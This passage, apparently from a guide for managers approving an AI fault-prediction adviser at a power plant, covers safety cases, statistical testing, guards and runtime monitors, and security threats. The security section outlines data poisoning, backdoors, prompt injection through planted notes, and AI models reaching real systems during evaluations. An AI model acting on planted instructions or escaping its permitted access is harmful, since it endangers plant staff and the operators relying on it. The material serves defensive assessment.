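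Stage three covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the pictures come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so the team must remove signs that British roads don't have. Heavy rain is too rare in the pictures, so the team adds synthetic examples. A designer who borrowed failure records from another company's generators would face similar problems. The team also sets aside verification data, which the developers must not see while they build the model.

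The developers then train many candidate models and log the reasons for their choices. If several models meet the requirements, the developers choose between them by weighing missed signs against false detections.

In the fifth stage, verification, testers who are independent of the developers look for realistic cases likely to cause trouble, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk. They can also increase simulated fog until the model fails, then compare that level with the worst fog the car is likely to drive through. For the adviser, testers could add noise to the vibration signal. Mathematical proof can sometimes guarantee that small changes to an input won't change the output, but current methods don't scale to many of the large neural networks that industry uses.

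At deployment, the team moves the model to the equipment that will run it. The car's computer needs a compressed version of the model, which may be less accurate, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer. The team also plans how to monitor the model in use. When a hospital system for diagnosing prostate cancer went into use, its team found a hazard that the designers had missed. The system could detect a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team then went back to the original hazard analysis.

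*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence. Another team applied the full method to a wildfire alert system, whose main hazards were missed fires and false alarms, similar to the adviser's two kinds of error.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, and its argument depends on engineers having already identified the right safety requirements for it. If they didn't consider that the adviser might miss a failure, as happened at CISA's fictional company, a team could complete all six stages without considering it either. The method also focuses on models trained on labelled examples, which include the adviser but not a language model that summarises its warnings. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error.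 The security branch of the argument needs a separate method.

Teams have used AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, so it is at least workable. How much it improves safety is less clear. Paterson and colleagues are still running case studies, which will give qualitative findings, and they consider the choice of precise safety metrics an open question.

### What the 2026 templates add

Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and found recurring weaknesses. Authors often argued that a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing whether the baseline was safe. Many didn't state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring after the system went live.

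The resulting templates have a place for each missing item. An author who makes a comparison has to name the comparator and the threshold. If the designer claims the adviser is as safe as monthly inspections, the director can then ask how many faults those inspections caught. If they caught only half, matching them is a poor standard. Every author also has to give quality criteria for the evidence and list the changes that would require a new assessment, which might include a new model version from the provider or a new type of bearing.

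Lee and colleagues also provide patterns for problems that AMLAS doesn't focus on, such as hazards that emerge only during testing and models that change after approval. These problems matter most for language models and agents, because an outside provider may update the model without the operator's knowledge.

A template can also make a weak argument look stronger than it is. One of the paper's example arguments is that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it follows a safety framework, and no system that follows the framework poses such a risk. The second premise would need a great deal of evidence. Another example is that a new language model is safe because earlier versions ran safely for over a year and the new one scores at least as well on safety benchmarks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning can't guarantee future behaviour. They demonstrate their approach on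 a government system for evaluating tenders, which is very different from a system in a power station.

### Criticisms and replies

A designer who wants approval has an incentive to choose evidence that supports it. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm a conclusion already reached. They think cases for the most advanced AI models are at risk of this because developers tend to argue for safety at release, when it is too late to change the design. They propose starting the case at the beginning of development and maintaining it until the system is retired.

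Feakins and colleagues discuss criticism from Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That is good practice, but a hurried designer could still write the whole case in the week before the approval meeting. The director could ask for dated drafts and a list of design changes that resulted from the case. If there are none, the case was probably written for show.

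Long safety cases are also hard to review. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control system whose safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers may spend so much effort finding the argument that they end up checking its presentation rather than its substance. A weak step in the argument is easy to miss and can matter a great deal. If a top claim depends on ten independent sub-claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

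That calculation also assumes that confidence in each sub-claim can be expressed as a number, and there is no agreed way to do so. Two competent engineers could read the same penetration test and reach quite different levels of confidence. Some sub-claims also back each other up, as the trip does for the adviser's warnings, so multiplying the numbers could make a case look weaker than it is. The director would learn more from a short list of the assumptions most likely to be wrong, with the consequences if each one is, than from a single confidence score.

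Gohar and colleagues want authors to record each objection on a standard card. They drew 16 criteria from 46 papers, including who raised the objection, why it matters, how the team answered it, what risk remains and when to review it. They also want teams to keep rejected objections. A card for the stolen password would record the new test with the contractor's login, the remaining risk from an employee with access to both sensors, and an instruction to repeat the test when a new contractor starts. A later reviewer could then see that the team had considered the problem and judge whether the answer was good enough. The researchers have tried the cards on two example systems but haven't yet tested them with users. A designer could still fill the cards with easy objections.

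Independent reviewers can look for the flaws that are hard to find. Under the GSN standard, they first make sure they understand the argument, then check its structure, then check that it is complete and unambiguous, and finally try to defeat it. The last step takes the most expertise, and outsiders usually know less about the system than its developers do. The director should choose the reviewers and give them time to question the maintenance crew as well as read the documents.

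Some AI researchers propose that reviewers consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is too dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence has already rejected risk cases, which their inventors intended as a replacement for safety cases.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models can produce objections quickly, but experts don't agree on which ones are good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed 171 AI-generated objections to two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Two experts had scored each objection from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered.

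Rohlinger and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The values ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. The lowest was for scoring the reasons why the cruise-control objections mattered. The experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 objections, or 56%, and about 57% would be expected by chance. Chance agreement was this high because both experts gave most of these objections the top score, so the low kappa makes their agreement look worse than it was. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether a reason was specific or generic.

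The researchers then trained a program to score the objections automatically. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match with the human scores. Because it was trained on objections on which the experts had agreed, it can imitate their shared judgement but can't determine what makes an objection good.

Yu and colleagues had four language models review four whole assurance cases, two from the car industry, one for a medical pump and one for messaging software. Each model reviewed each case against each of the four steps of the GSN standard, using three styles of prompt and five runs of each, which produced 960 reviews. The models rated the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average ratings were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but their agreement on individual ratings was close to chance, and was worse than chance in nine of 12 comparisons.

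A human assessor also scored the reviews, again with 1 as the best mark. With detailed instructions and an example, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 1.95 for informativeness, coherence and usefulness combined. GPT-4o with a bare prompt averaged 3.59. All four models missed some unfinished goals and reported some problems that did not exist. In the pump case, which used the label G3 for two different goals, Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that neither had supporting evidence, though one did. The scores are uncertain because one person assigned all of them, following guidelines agreed with a colleague.

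These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones are far more capable and probably make fewer such mistakes. But the models raised some of the false objections because the cases referred to documents that the researchers couldn't give them, and a better model would have the same problem. A company that wants a useful review therefore has to supply the test reports and network diagrams along with the argument. It needs the same control over these documents as over its other plant data.

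## What evidence shows that the system is safe enough?

Safety evidence begins with hazard analysis, in which engineers work out how a system could hurt people or damage the plant. The designer should do this before running any tests, because the hazards determine what the tests must measure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that didn't cover every hazard. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the effects of a single faulty sensor.

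An AI system can cause harm through a wrong, missing or late output. The table gives examples for the generator adviser and the version that changes the generator's load.

| Failure | Adviser that only sends warnings | Version that changes the load |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | It rates a worn bearing as healthy, the crew skips the inspection, and the part breaks with someone nearby. | It raises the load on a damaged generator. |
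| No output | The software crashes, and planners take the lack of warnings to mean that every machine is healthy. | The generator stays at its last setting while conditions change. |
| Late output | A warning comes two days ahead instead of 30, and the crew keeps the machine running while it waits for a part. | The command to reduce the load comes after the generator has overheated. |

If the adviser crashes, operators can easily overlook it, because an empty list of warnings also appears when the plant is healthy. The adviser could send an hourly message to confirm that it is running, with an alarm if the messages stop. CISA warns that adding AI to an OT network inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail, and wants companies to cover these failures in their existing safety procedures.

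A remedy can also create a hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire-suppression system, whose own failures engineers then have to analyse. The generator's automatic trip protects the crew from a worn part, but a false trip could cut off power to a hospital. The engineers therefore repeat the analysis after each change until they find no new hazards.

### How much can a test prove?

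The director also needs to know how often the adviser will miss a fault. For a relay or a valve, engineers can often consult failure records for thousands of similar parts. AI has no such records, and in 2024 CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" in a larger system. They also thought testing alone could not provide significant assurance of safety, because most AI systems are far too complex to test adequately.

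A test can put an upper limit on the failure rate, provided that the trials are independent and representative of real use. If a system fails with probability p each time it is needed, the chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If this chance is at most 5%, a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p. This requires at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) trials, which is roughly 3/p when p is small, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

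IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, grades protective functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, each level sets a range for the probability of failure per demand. The table shows how many failure-free trials would be needed to show that this probability is below the top of each range. The last column assumes a fleet of 30 generators with 60 faults a year.

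| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | Time for the fleet to produce that many faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 | 6 months |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 500 years |

The adviser's 18 timely warnings in 20 failures would not support even SIL 1. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100, the designer needs 299 trials with no misses, or 473 if the test plan allows one miss. Even a test with no misses would not be enough to assign the adviser a SIL, because IEC 61508 also sets requirements for how engineers design and develop the system.

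For functions that work continuously, the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. SIL 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours. To show this for the load-changing version by testing alone, a designer would need to run it for about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which would take 34 years on one machine.

### When the calculation doesn't hold

The formula assumes that the test cases resemble real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% when tested on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% when tested on 100 cats and 900 dogs. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, it would be 90.7%. The adviser's score could be skewed in the same way if the test records contained too many bearing failures, which the adviser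 predicts well, and too few electrical ones.

Wiesbrock proposes that engineers describe the operating environment as a set of conditions, estimate how often each occurs and how they depend on each other, and draw test cases in those proportions. Wiesbrock demonstrates this for automatic train operation, with conditions such as weather, track and signals. The method depends on accurate estimates, and a test set drawn this way will contain few examples of a rare danger. If the adviser always missed a type of failure that accounts for one fault in 200, it would still have a 22% chance of passing 299 trials without a miss. The designer therefore needs a second set of tests that concentrates on rare and severe failures. These tests can reveal weaknesses, but the designer should leave their results out of the overall failure rate.

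Trials also have to be independent. Three hundred recordings of the same three worn bearings are closer to three trials than to 300. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, where they tested three language models on reading a chemical's official record and listing its hazard statements. They gave each model the same nine chemicals ten times. The best model, GPT-5-mini, made no errors in 90 runs, and they estimated its failure rate at between 0.05% and 3.6%. When they counted each chemical only once, the upper figure rose to 33.5%. The simple formula gives a similar upper limit of 28% for nine trials without a failure.

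Finally, the system and its surroundings have to stay the same. Drift makes old test cases less representative, and retraining produces an untested model. The new model may well be better, but strictly speaking the count of failure-free trials goes back to zero. The designer can run the new model on the old test cases, as long as the developers didn't train it on them.

### Has anyone found a method since 2024?

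Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate the failure probability that the regulators said nobody could quantify. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) estimates it for an emergency braking system that uses machine learning to detect signs. The paper puts the detector's failure probability into a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to calculate how part failures combine to cause an accident. The calculation treats each missed image as a random event.

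This assumption matters a great deal. Suppose a detector misses one image in ten, and the brakes need only one detection in three images. If the misses are random, the detector will miss all three about once in 1,000 times, but if it can't recognise that kind of sign, it will miss all three every time. The 2025 paper acknowledges that in the worst case the detector is consistently wrong.

Tunctürk and colleagues model how several AI components fail together. They estimate a range for each model's failure rate, then calculate a range for the whole system, including failures of the program that combines the models' answers. These ranges reflect different starting assumptions but not sampling error. They also chose the mix of easy and hard chemicals themselves, without a record of real requests to base it on.

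The regulators' statement is therefore out of date if it means that nobody can calculate a figure. It still holds in practice, because these figures depend on assumptions that a designer can rarely confirm for a new system. A director could use the figures to compare two designs, but should be wary of a claim that an AI component on its own fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

### Guards and safe states

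If the designer can't show that the AI is reliable enough, other parts of the system have to keep it safe. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest using conventional systems to limit the AI's inputs and outputs. If every output within the limits is safe, even an unexpected AI failure is less likely to cause harm. For example, a guard for the load-changing version might reject any command outside 40% to 90% of the generator's rated load, or any change faster than 2% a minute. Engineers can test these few rules far more thoroughly than a neural network.

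Bloomfield and Rushby say that guards suit tasks where a good answer is hard to find but easier to check. They point out that operators can monitor a reactor core with a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without a detailed model of what happens inside. Similarly, the generator's trip needs to measure only vibration, although the adviser may use hundreds of readings to predict a failure.

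*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains how this arrangement fits IEC 61508. Engineers must make the guard sufficiently independent of the AI, and look for causes that could disable both and for failures that could spread from one to the other. They can then treat the AI as unrelated to safety and build the guard to the SIL that the AI would otherwise have needed, so they do not have to prove a SIL for a neural network.

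The engineers still have to decide how reliable each part must be. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800, guidance on AI safety in road vehicles, for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into failure targets for the AI. According to the paper, nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a driver to take over.

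The generator's engineers could work back from the accident. Suppose a dangerous fault develops once a year, and the trip fails in one demand out of 500, which is within SIL 2. With the trip alone, the company could expect an unprotected breakdown about once in 500 years. If the adviser also catches 90% of the faults in time for a repair, the interval rises to about 5,000 years, provided the trip is no more likely to fail on the faults the adviser misses. The director should first ask whether 500 years is acceptable. If it is, the crew's safety doesn't depend on the adviser's accuracy, and the small number of past failures in the test matters much less. The engineers would need to repeat the calculation for failures that don't cause vibration.

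A guard also needs a safe state to put the plant into, which is not always a full stop. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. Similarly, a generator that supplies a hospital might have to run at reduced load until a backup starts. The designer should test the move to the safe state from several starting points, including full load and halfway through a change.

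The three regulators expect AI to be very hard to justify where a failure would be extremely serious, and warn that in some uses conventional technology can't step in effectively. But they also describe a robot that takes over hazardous work in a glove box, the sealed container in which workers handle radioactive material. The risk that the AI damages the container may be negligible compared with the reduction in the workers' radiation dose. An approving authority that considered only how the AI might fail would overlook this benefit.

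### When the AI and its guard fail together

The cases that confuse an AI system may also be hard for its guard, so a guard that caught 99% of dangerous outputs in its own test may catch fewer in use. Suppose the AI produces a dangerous output in 5% of demands. If the guard's misses are independent of the AI's failures, it misses 1% of these outputs, and one gets through in 5% × 1% = 0.05% of demands, or one in 2,000. If the guard instead misses 20% of them, the rate is 5% × 20% = 1%, or one in 100, which is 20 times as high.

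The designer therefore has to test the guard on the AI's actual mistakes. Showing with 95% confidence that the guard misses fewer than 1% of them requires a test in which it catches 299 mistakes out of 299. An AI that fails in 5% of demands would take about 6,000 demands to produce that many. Engineers can speed this up by deliberately causing the AI to fail, but the resulting mistakes may be easier to catch than natural ones.

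*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists objections reviewers can raise against a guard. The AI and the guard may both rely on an outside service such as GPS, or their sensors may perform poorly in the same situations. A guard can also go out of date as sensors age or the environment changes. In the generator example, a loose mounting could weaken the vibration signal to both the adviser's sensor and the trip's, even though each has its own wiring and power supply.

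Improving the AI can make the whole system less safe. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this with a simulated car driven by a neural network. A separate monitor used a laser sensor to detect obstacles and apply the brakes. The researchers saved five versions of the network during training and ran each through 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed every crash with the monitor switched on to see whether it would have braked in time.

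In the scenarios with extra vehicles, the second version of the network crashed 0.69 times per kilometre without the monitor, and the fifth version 0.51 times. But the monitor prevented 75% of the second version's crashes and only 60% of the fifth's, so with the monitor on, the fifth version crashed 18% more often than the second. Further training had taught the network to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor was good at preventing, and the monitor could not prevent a larger share of those that remained. An engineer who assumed that the monitor still worked as well as before would have underestimated the average crash rate across all traffic conditions by 39%.

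The simulated car was far worse than any real product, and Terrosi and colleagues don't claim to know how common this effect is. Their experiment shows only that it can happen, but that is enough to rule out any safety argument that depends on it being impossible. When a provider retrains a model, the designer should test the new version together with its guard, even if the guard hasn't changed.

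### Staying within the operating limits

Test results apply only within the operating limits, so the designer must show that the system can detect when it is outside them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of monitor on a model that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft is within stated limits, such as those on its angle and distance from the runway. The second checks for inputs unlike the training data, such as an unusually bright picture. The third checks inside the model for patterns that differ from those it produces when its answers are correct.

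Without monitors, the model made an error on about 20% of the 2,212 test images. The three monitors together caught about half of these errors. They also rejected another 31% of the test images, all of which the model had handled correctly. The researchers think the monitors reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

A monitor's detection rate can be misleading by itself. When the researchers added heavy noise to the images, the monitor for unusual inputs caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. A designer should therefore report how often a monitor rejects good inputs as well as how many errors it catches.

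The first type of monitor could be as simple as a thermometer that marks the adviser's warnings as unreliable above 35°C. The second might detect a vibration pattern from a new type of bearing. False rejections would be much less serious than during a landing, because the crew could inspect the machine instead. But if the adviser rejected a third of its readings, the company would need so many inspections that it might as well keep the old schedule.

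The designer should also compare the training data with the limits. Dario and colleagues found that about 64% of the training images in a public dataset met their limits for landing, and they removed the rest. A similar check might show that the adviser had learned mostly from generators running at half load, although the company intends to run its own at full load.

### Late answers and partial failures

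CISA warns that AI may be too slow for the strict timing requirements of OT, and that this matters more when the AI takes part in control. A cloud service adds further delay. An hour's delay makes no difference to a warning meant to come 30 days ahead, but the load-changing version might have to respond within a second.

An average response time is poor evidence, because a single late command can cause damage. The designer should measure the full time from sensor to equipment under the heaviest expected traffic, including during a restart and after a lost connection, and count every late command as a failure. The formula for failure-free trials then also applies to timing. A watchdog, a simple timer that acts when an expected signal doesn't come, can put the plant into its safe state without waiting for the AI.

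CISA also wants AI systems to fail gracefully, without disrupting critical operations. For the adviser, the designer could run an illustrative series of tests on a copy of the system:

- Disconnect one vibration sensor. The adviser should mark the machine as "not assessed", never as healthy.
- Freeze a sensor at its last normal reading. The adviser should notice that the value has stopped varying.
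- Cut the connection to the provider. The planners should get an alarm, and fixed inspections should resume within one working day.
- Restore everything. The adviser should stay offline until someone has checked the readings it missed.

A frozen sensor is probably the most dangerous of these faults, because its readings look normal.

### Standards for AI and functional safety

No established international standard yet covers how to apply IEC 61508 to a neural network. In January 2024, ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, jointly published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI (ISO/IEC, 2024). The report describes three situations: AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The load-changing version with its guard belongs to the second.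 A technical report sets no requirements, so a company can't comply with it as it can with IEC 61508.

TS 22440, a technical specification in several parts, is meant to supply the requirements. DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 1 as a project covering the same three situations and intended for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 will contain application examples. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period for Part 3's committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, and a draft at that stage can still change considerably. A designer who uses the drafts should record which version they used, because the final text may require different evidence.

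### Language models in safety decisions

CISA and its partners say LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and an LLM can give staff false information that looks plausible. The agencies still see uses for LLMs in supporting decisions and planning maintenance, so their objection wouldn't rule out using an LLM to summarise the adviser's warnings.

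There is a reasonable case for allowing more. Wiesbrock argues that an AI system will always make some mistakes and is useful if it does statistically better than the alternatives. In a control room, the alternative may be a tired operator facing 200 alarms. If an LLM picked out the urgent alarm more reliably, keeping it out could lead to deaths. LLMs are also easier to test than systems that predict rare mechanical failures. A designer could give an LLM 3,000 different written alarm scenarios in a day, while a fleet of 30 generators would take 50 years to produce that many faults. The models have improved greatly since CISA published its guidance in December 2025.

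But better models don't remove the need for evidence. Invented scenarios may not resemble real emergencies, in which case 3,000 of them prove little. A hosted model can also change after the test. Tunctürk and colleagues used two hosted models without fixing a dated version, so anyone repeating their experiment might be testing different software. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that critical systems need different methods of development and justification, not just more effort with everyday methods.

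When Tunctürk and colleagues modelled a majority vote among their three LLMs, the vote protected against the worst model but did not clearly beat the best one. They estimated that the vote would fail between 3.6% and 6.2% of the time. It failed in only one of 90 actual runs, so the estimate was probably too high. The program that counts the votes can also fail, and adding more models would not fix that. If it failed on 5% of requests, voting would lose most of its advantage over even the second-best model.

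An LLM could probably do more where a guard can check its output. It might propose changes to the generator's load while a conventional guard, built to the required SIL, rejects any unsafe command. The guard would make the safety decision, which is consistent with CISA's position. Ranking alarms in an emergency is harder to protect, because a simple guard can't easily detect when the LLM puts the most important alarm at the bottom of the list. For that use, CISA's position seems right until a designer can show how often such mistakes happen, using records of real emergencies that were not in the model's training data.

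## What evidence shows that the system can withstand attack?

The failure rates in the safety evidence apply only if faults occur by chance, but attackers choose their moment and method. If the generator adviser misreads one pattern of readings in 10,000, a test on 299 random faults has a 97% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds that pattern can use it every time. The designer therefore has to show which routes an attacker could take and what would block or expose each one.

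The evidence goes into a security file. The table lists the file's parts in the order the director should read them, because a mistake in one part undermines the parts below it.

| Part of the file | What the director should see | What would justify refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary and data flows | Every connection, with its direction, purpose and owner, checked against recorded traffic | Nobody can explain a connection in the recording, or the diagram stops where the provider's cloud begins |
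| Threat model | Attackers' goals, starting access and routes to harm, with a date | It leaves out attacks on the AI itself, or dismisses a route only because it would take too much work |
| Controls | The safeguard against each route, with proof that it is installed and switched on | A route to serious harm has no safeguard except a written rule |
| Tests of the controls | The testers' access, time, tools and restrictions, as well as their findings | The designer excluded the likeliest route, or nobody retested the fixes |
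| Remaining weaknesses | Each weakness, its possible effect on the plant, its owner and a deadline | A serious weakness has neither a fix nor other protection |

### Where the system begins and ends

Assessors examine only what lies inside the boundary, so a designer can make a system look safer by drawing it tightly. In a January outline of security controls for predictive AI, NIST (2026) wants companies to record the approved configuration of the machine-learning software, the data pipeline and the model, as well as the computers they run on. All of these belong inside the boundary. In this illustration, the adviser has five data flows:

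- Readings go from the sensor database to the adviser.
- Maintenance records go into the training data.
- Warnings go to the planners.
- New model versions come from the provider.
- The provider's engineers log in remotely to investigate faults.

Designers are likely to remember to include the readings and warnings in the diagram, because the product can't work without them. Model updates and remote logins are easier to forget, and they give outsiders a way in. CISA warns that vendors who disclose too little may hide functions that make external connections. The company can check the diagram by recording network traffic for several weeks, preferably including a maintenance shutdown, when contractors connect their own laptops.

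### What an attacker might try

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get it. CISA recommends two catalogues of attackers' methods from the research organisation MITRE: ATT&CK for computer networks in general and ATLAS for AI. Neither catalogue covers conditions at a particular site, such as the maintenance team having stopped its monthly inspections. The designer should therefore also start from the harm, such as a worn bearing that nobody notices, and work back to everything an attacker could change to cause it.

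AI adds four main threats. The first is poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from. In NIST's example of predictive maintenance, the company updates the model using records of the maintenance its machines turn out to need. Anyone who can edit those records could train the model to treat a worn bearing as normal. If they can also edit the test records, the model will still get a good score. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal it. The main defences are a record of where each batch of data came from, strict limits on who can change the data, and test records that the training team can't alter.

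Manipulated inputs can cause a trained model to produce wrong outputs. The attacker with the contractor's password crudely replaced the vibration readings, but small changes aimed at a model's weak points can also work. In either case, the company needs to verify that readings come from the right sensor and haven't changed on the way. Comparing them with the trip's sensor provides a further check.

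Prompt injection affects language models, which can treat text in their input as instructions. The adviser accepts only numbers, so it isn't vulnerable. A language model that summarises the adviser's warnings could be vulnerable if it also reads the crew's notes or suppliers' manuals, because a sentence planted in them might lead it to leave out a warning. Filters catch some of these attempts, but the designer should assume that one will eventually succeed. The planners should see the original warnings next to the summary, and the language model should have access only to what it needs.

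Finally, an attacker may steal the model or the plant's data. CISA points out that a central store of operational data can help attackers plan more targeted damage to the plant. Knowledge of the model helps them deceive it, and they may be able to work out how it behaves by sending it many queries. The company can limit queries, track outgoing data and send the provider only the readings it needs. Preventing theft is important because the company can't undo the loss of data such as a network diagram, as it can repair a poisoned model by retraining it from clean records.

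The designer also has to estimate the attackers' skill and budget, and older estimates are probably too low. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help. The models' safeguards were off, no defenders were watching, and a set-up error gave the attackers a head start. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run cost only about $50.

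Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Cheap open models have helped lower the cost of attacks, but the weaknesses attackers exploit are not new. A threat model from 2025 may therefore list the right attack routes but underestimate how many people could use them. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years, which is well within the adviser's likely working life.

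### Zones and security levels

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Engineers who follow it group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control the connections between zones, called conduits. They then set a target security level for each zone, based on the attack it should withstand.

| Security level | Attack the zone should withstand |
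|---|---|
| SL 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| SL 2 | A deliberate attack by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| SL 3 | A sophisticated attack with moderate resources, knowledge of industrial systems and moderate motivation |
| SL 4 | A sophisticated attack with extensive resources, knowledge of industrial systems and high motivation |

The generator's automatic trip should have its own zone, separate from the ordinary controllers. The sensor database could be in a third zone and the adviser in a fourth, between the plant and the business network. An intruder who takes over the adviser would then have to cross at least one more controlled connection to reach the machinery.

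These levels assume that more sophisticated attacks need more resources. AI weakens that assumption, because an attacker with $50 and a capable model may be able to use SL 3 methods on an SL 2 budget. A company that chose SL 2 because it thought no wealthy attacker would be interested in it should reconsider.

The standard also distinguishes the target level, the level a product is capable of, and the level the installed system achieves. A firewall capable of SL 3 may achieve far less if someone has left a rule open for a contractor. The director needs evidence of the achieved level, which a supplier's certificate can't provide. Unlike the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, security levels have no failure rates attached, so the director can't use them to calculate how often the generator might hurt someone.

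The 2013 edition of IEC 62443-3-3 lists requirements for a whole system, but none are specific to training data or models. A plant could meet them all and still train the AI adviser on poisoned records.

### Sending data out without letting anyone in

In the simplest version of the outward-only design that CISA prefers, the sensor database starts every transfer and the firewall rejects every connection from outside. The readings go to a staging server, where the company can log and inspect them before the adviser collects them.

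An ordinary connection still carries replies, which an attacker might exploit. A data diode physically blocks replies, usually with an optical link that has a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. The receiver can't request lost data, so the sender should number each batch to make gaps visible.

The diode protects the generator's controllers from an intruder in the adviser, but it would still pass false readings to the adviser. The attacker who changed the sensor database would therefore defeat this design, so the company would still need the comparison with the trip's sensor.

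One-way transfer also conflicts with another CISA suggestion, that staff should ideally monitor the AI on the plant's existing control screens. If the AI is outside the OT network, its results would have to be sent back into the network to appear on those screens. A separate control-room screen connected only to the business network would avoid this, but would be somewhat less convenient.

The version that changes the generator's load can't use a purely one-way design, because its commands have to reach the controllers. The designer could restrict the inward connection to a single number, the requested load, and place the guard on the plant's side. The guard would reject any other message and any unsafe load. CISA advises companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, so the director should also ask why a person can't enter the number.

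### Permissions, isolation and logs

The principle of least privilege is that each person or program has only the access it needs. NIST applies this to AI agents, training pipelines and monitoring software as well as staff, and suggests a separate identity for each. The adviser needs permission to read the staged data and send warnings, but not to change readings. The program that retrains it doesn't need permission to send warnings.

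An agent needs closer attention because it can combine its permissions in ways that nobody planned. Suppose the company adds one that reads maintenance notes, looks up network diagrams and emails suppliers. Each permission seems reasonable, but a planted instruction in a note could lead the agent to email the diagrams to an attacker. Removing its access to the diagrams or requiring a person to send each email would prevent this. Telling the agent not to share diagrams would be much weaker protection.

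Isolation should also not depend on the agent's cooperation. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The company should run an agent on a separate machine, block every network destination the agent doesn't need and check that there are no forgotten passwords it can reach. A tester can then log in as the agent and try everything it isn't supposed to do.

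Logs help the company notice an attack and work out what happened. CISA wants them to include timestamps, inputs and outputs, and to identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines. If an agent uses a planner's account, an investigator may not be able to tell which of them ordered a part. The company should store the logs where neither the adviser nor its administrators can edit them. It also has to decide who responds to alerts at night.

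### Comparing the control sets

An assessor can use a published control set to check whether the designer has forgotten anything. The table compares four control sets that cover AI and lists the question each would lead an assessor to ask about the adviser's readings.

| Control set | What the assessor checks | Question about the adviser's readings | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Whether the company achieves broad security outcomes | Does the company manage access to the data its AI uses? | Preliminary draft from December 2025; NIST is reviewing comments |
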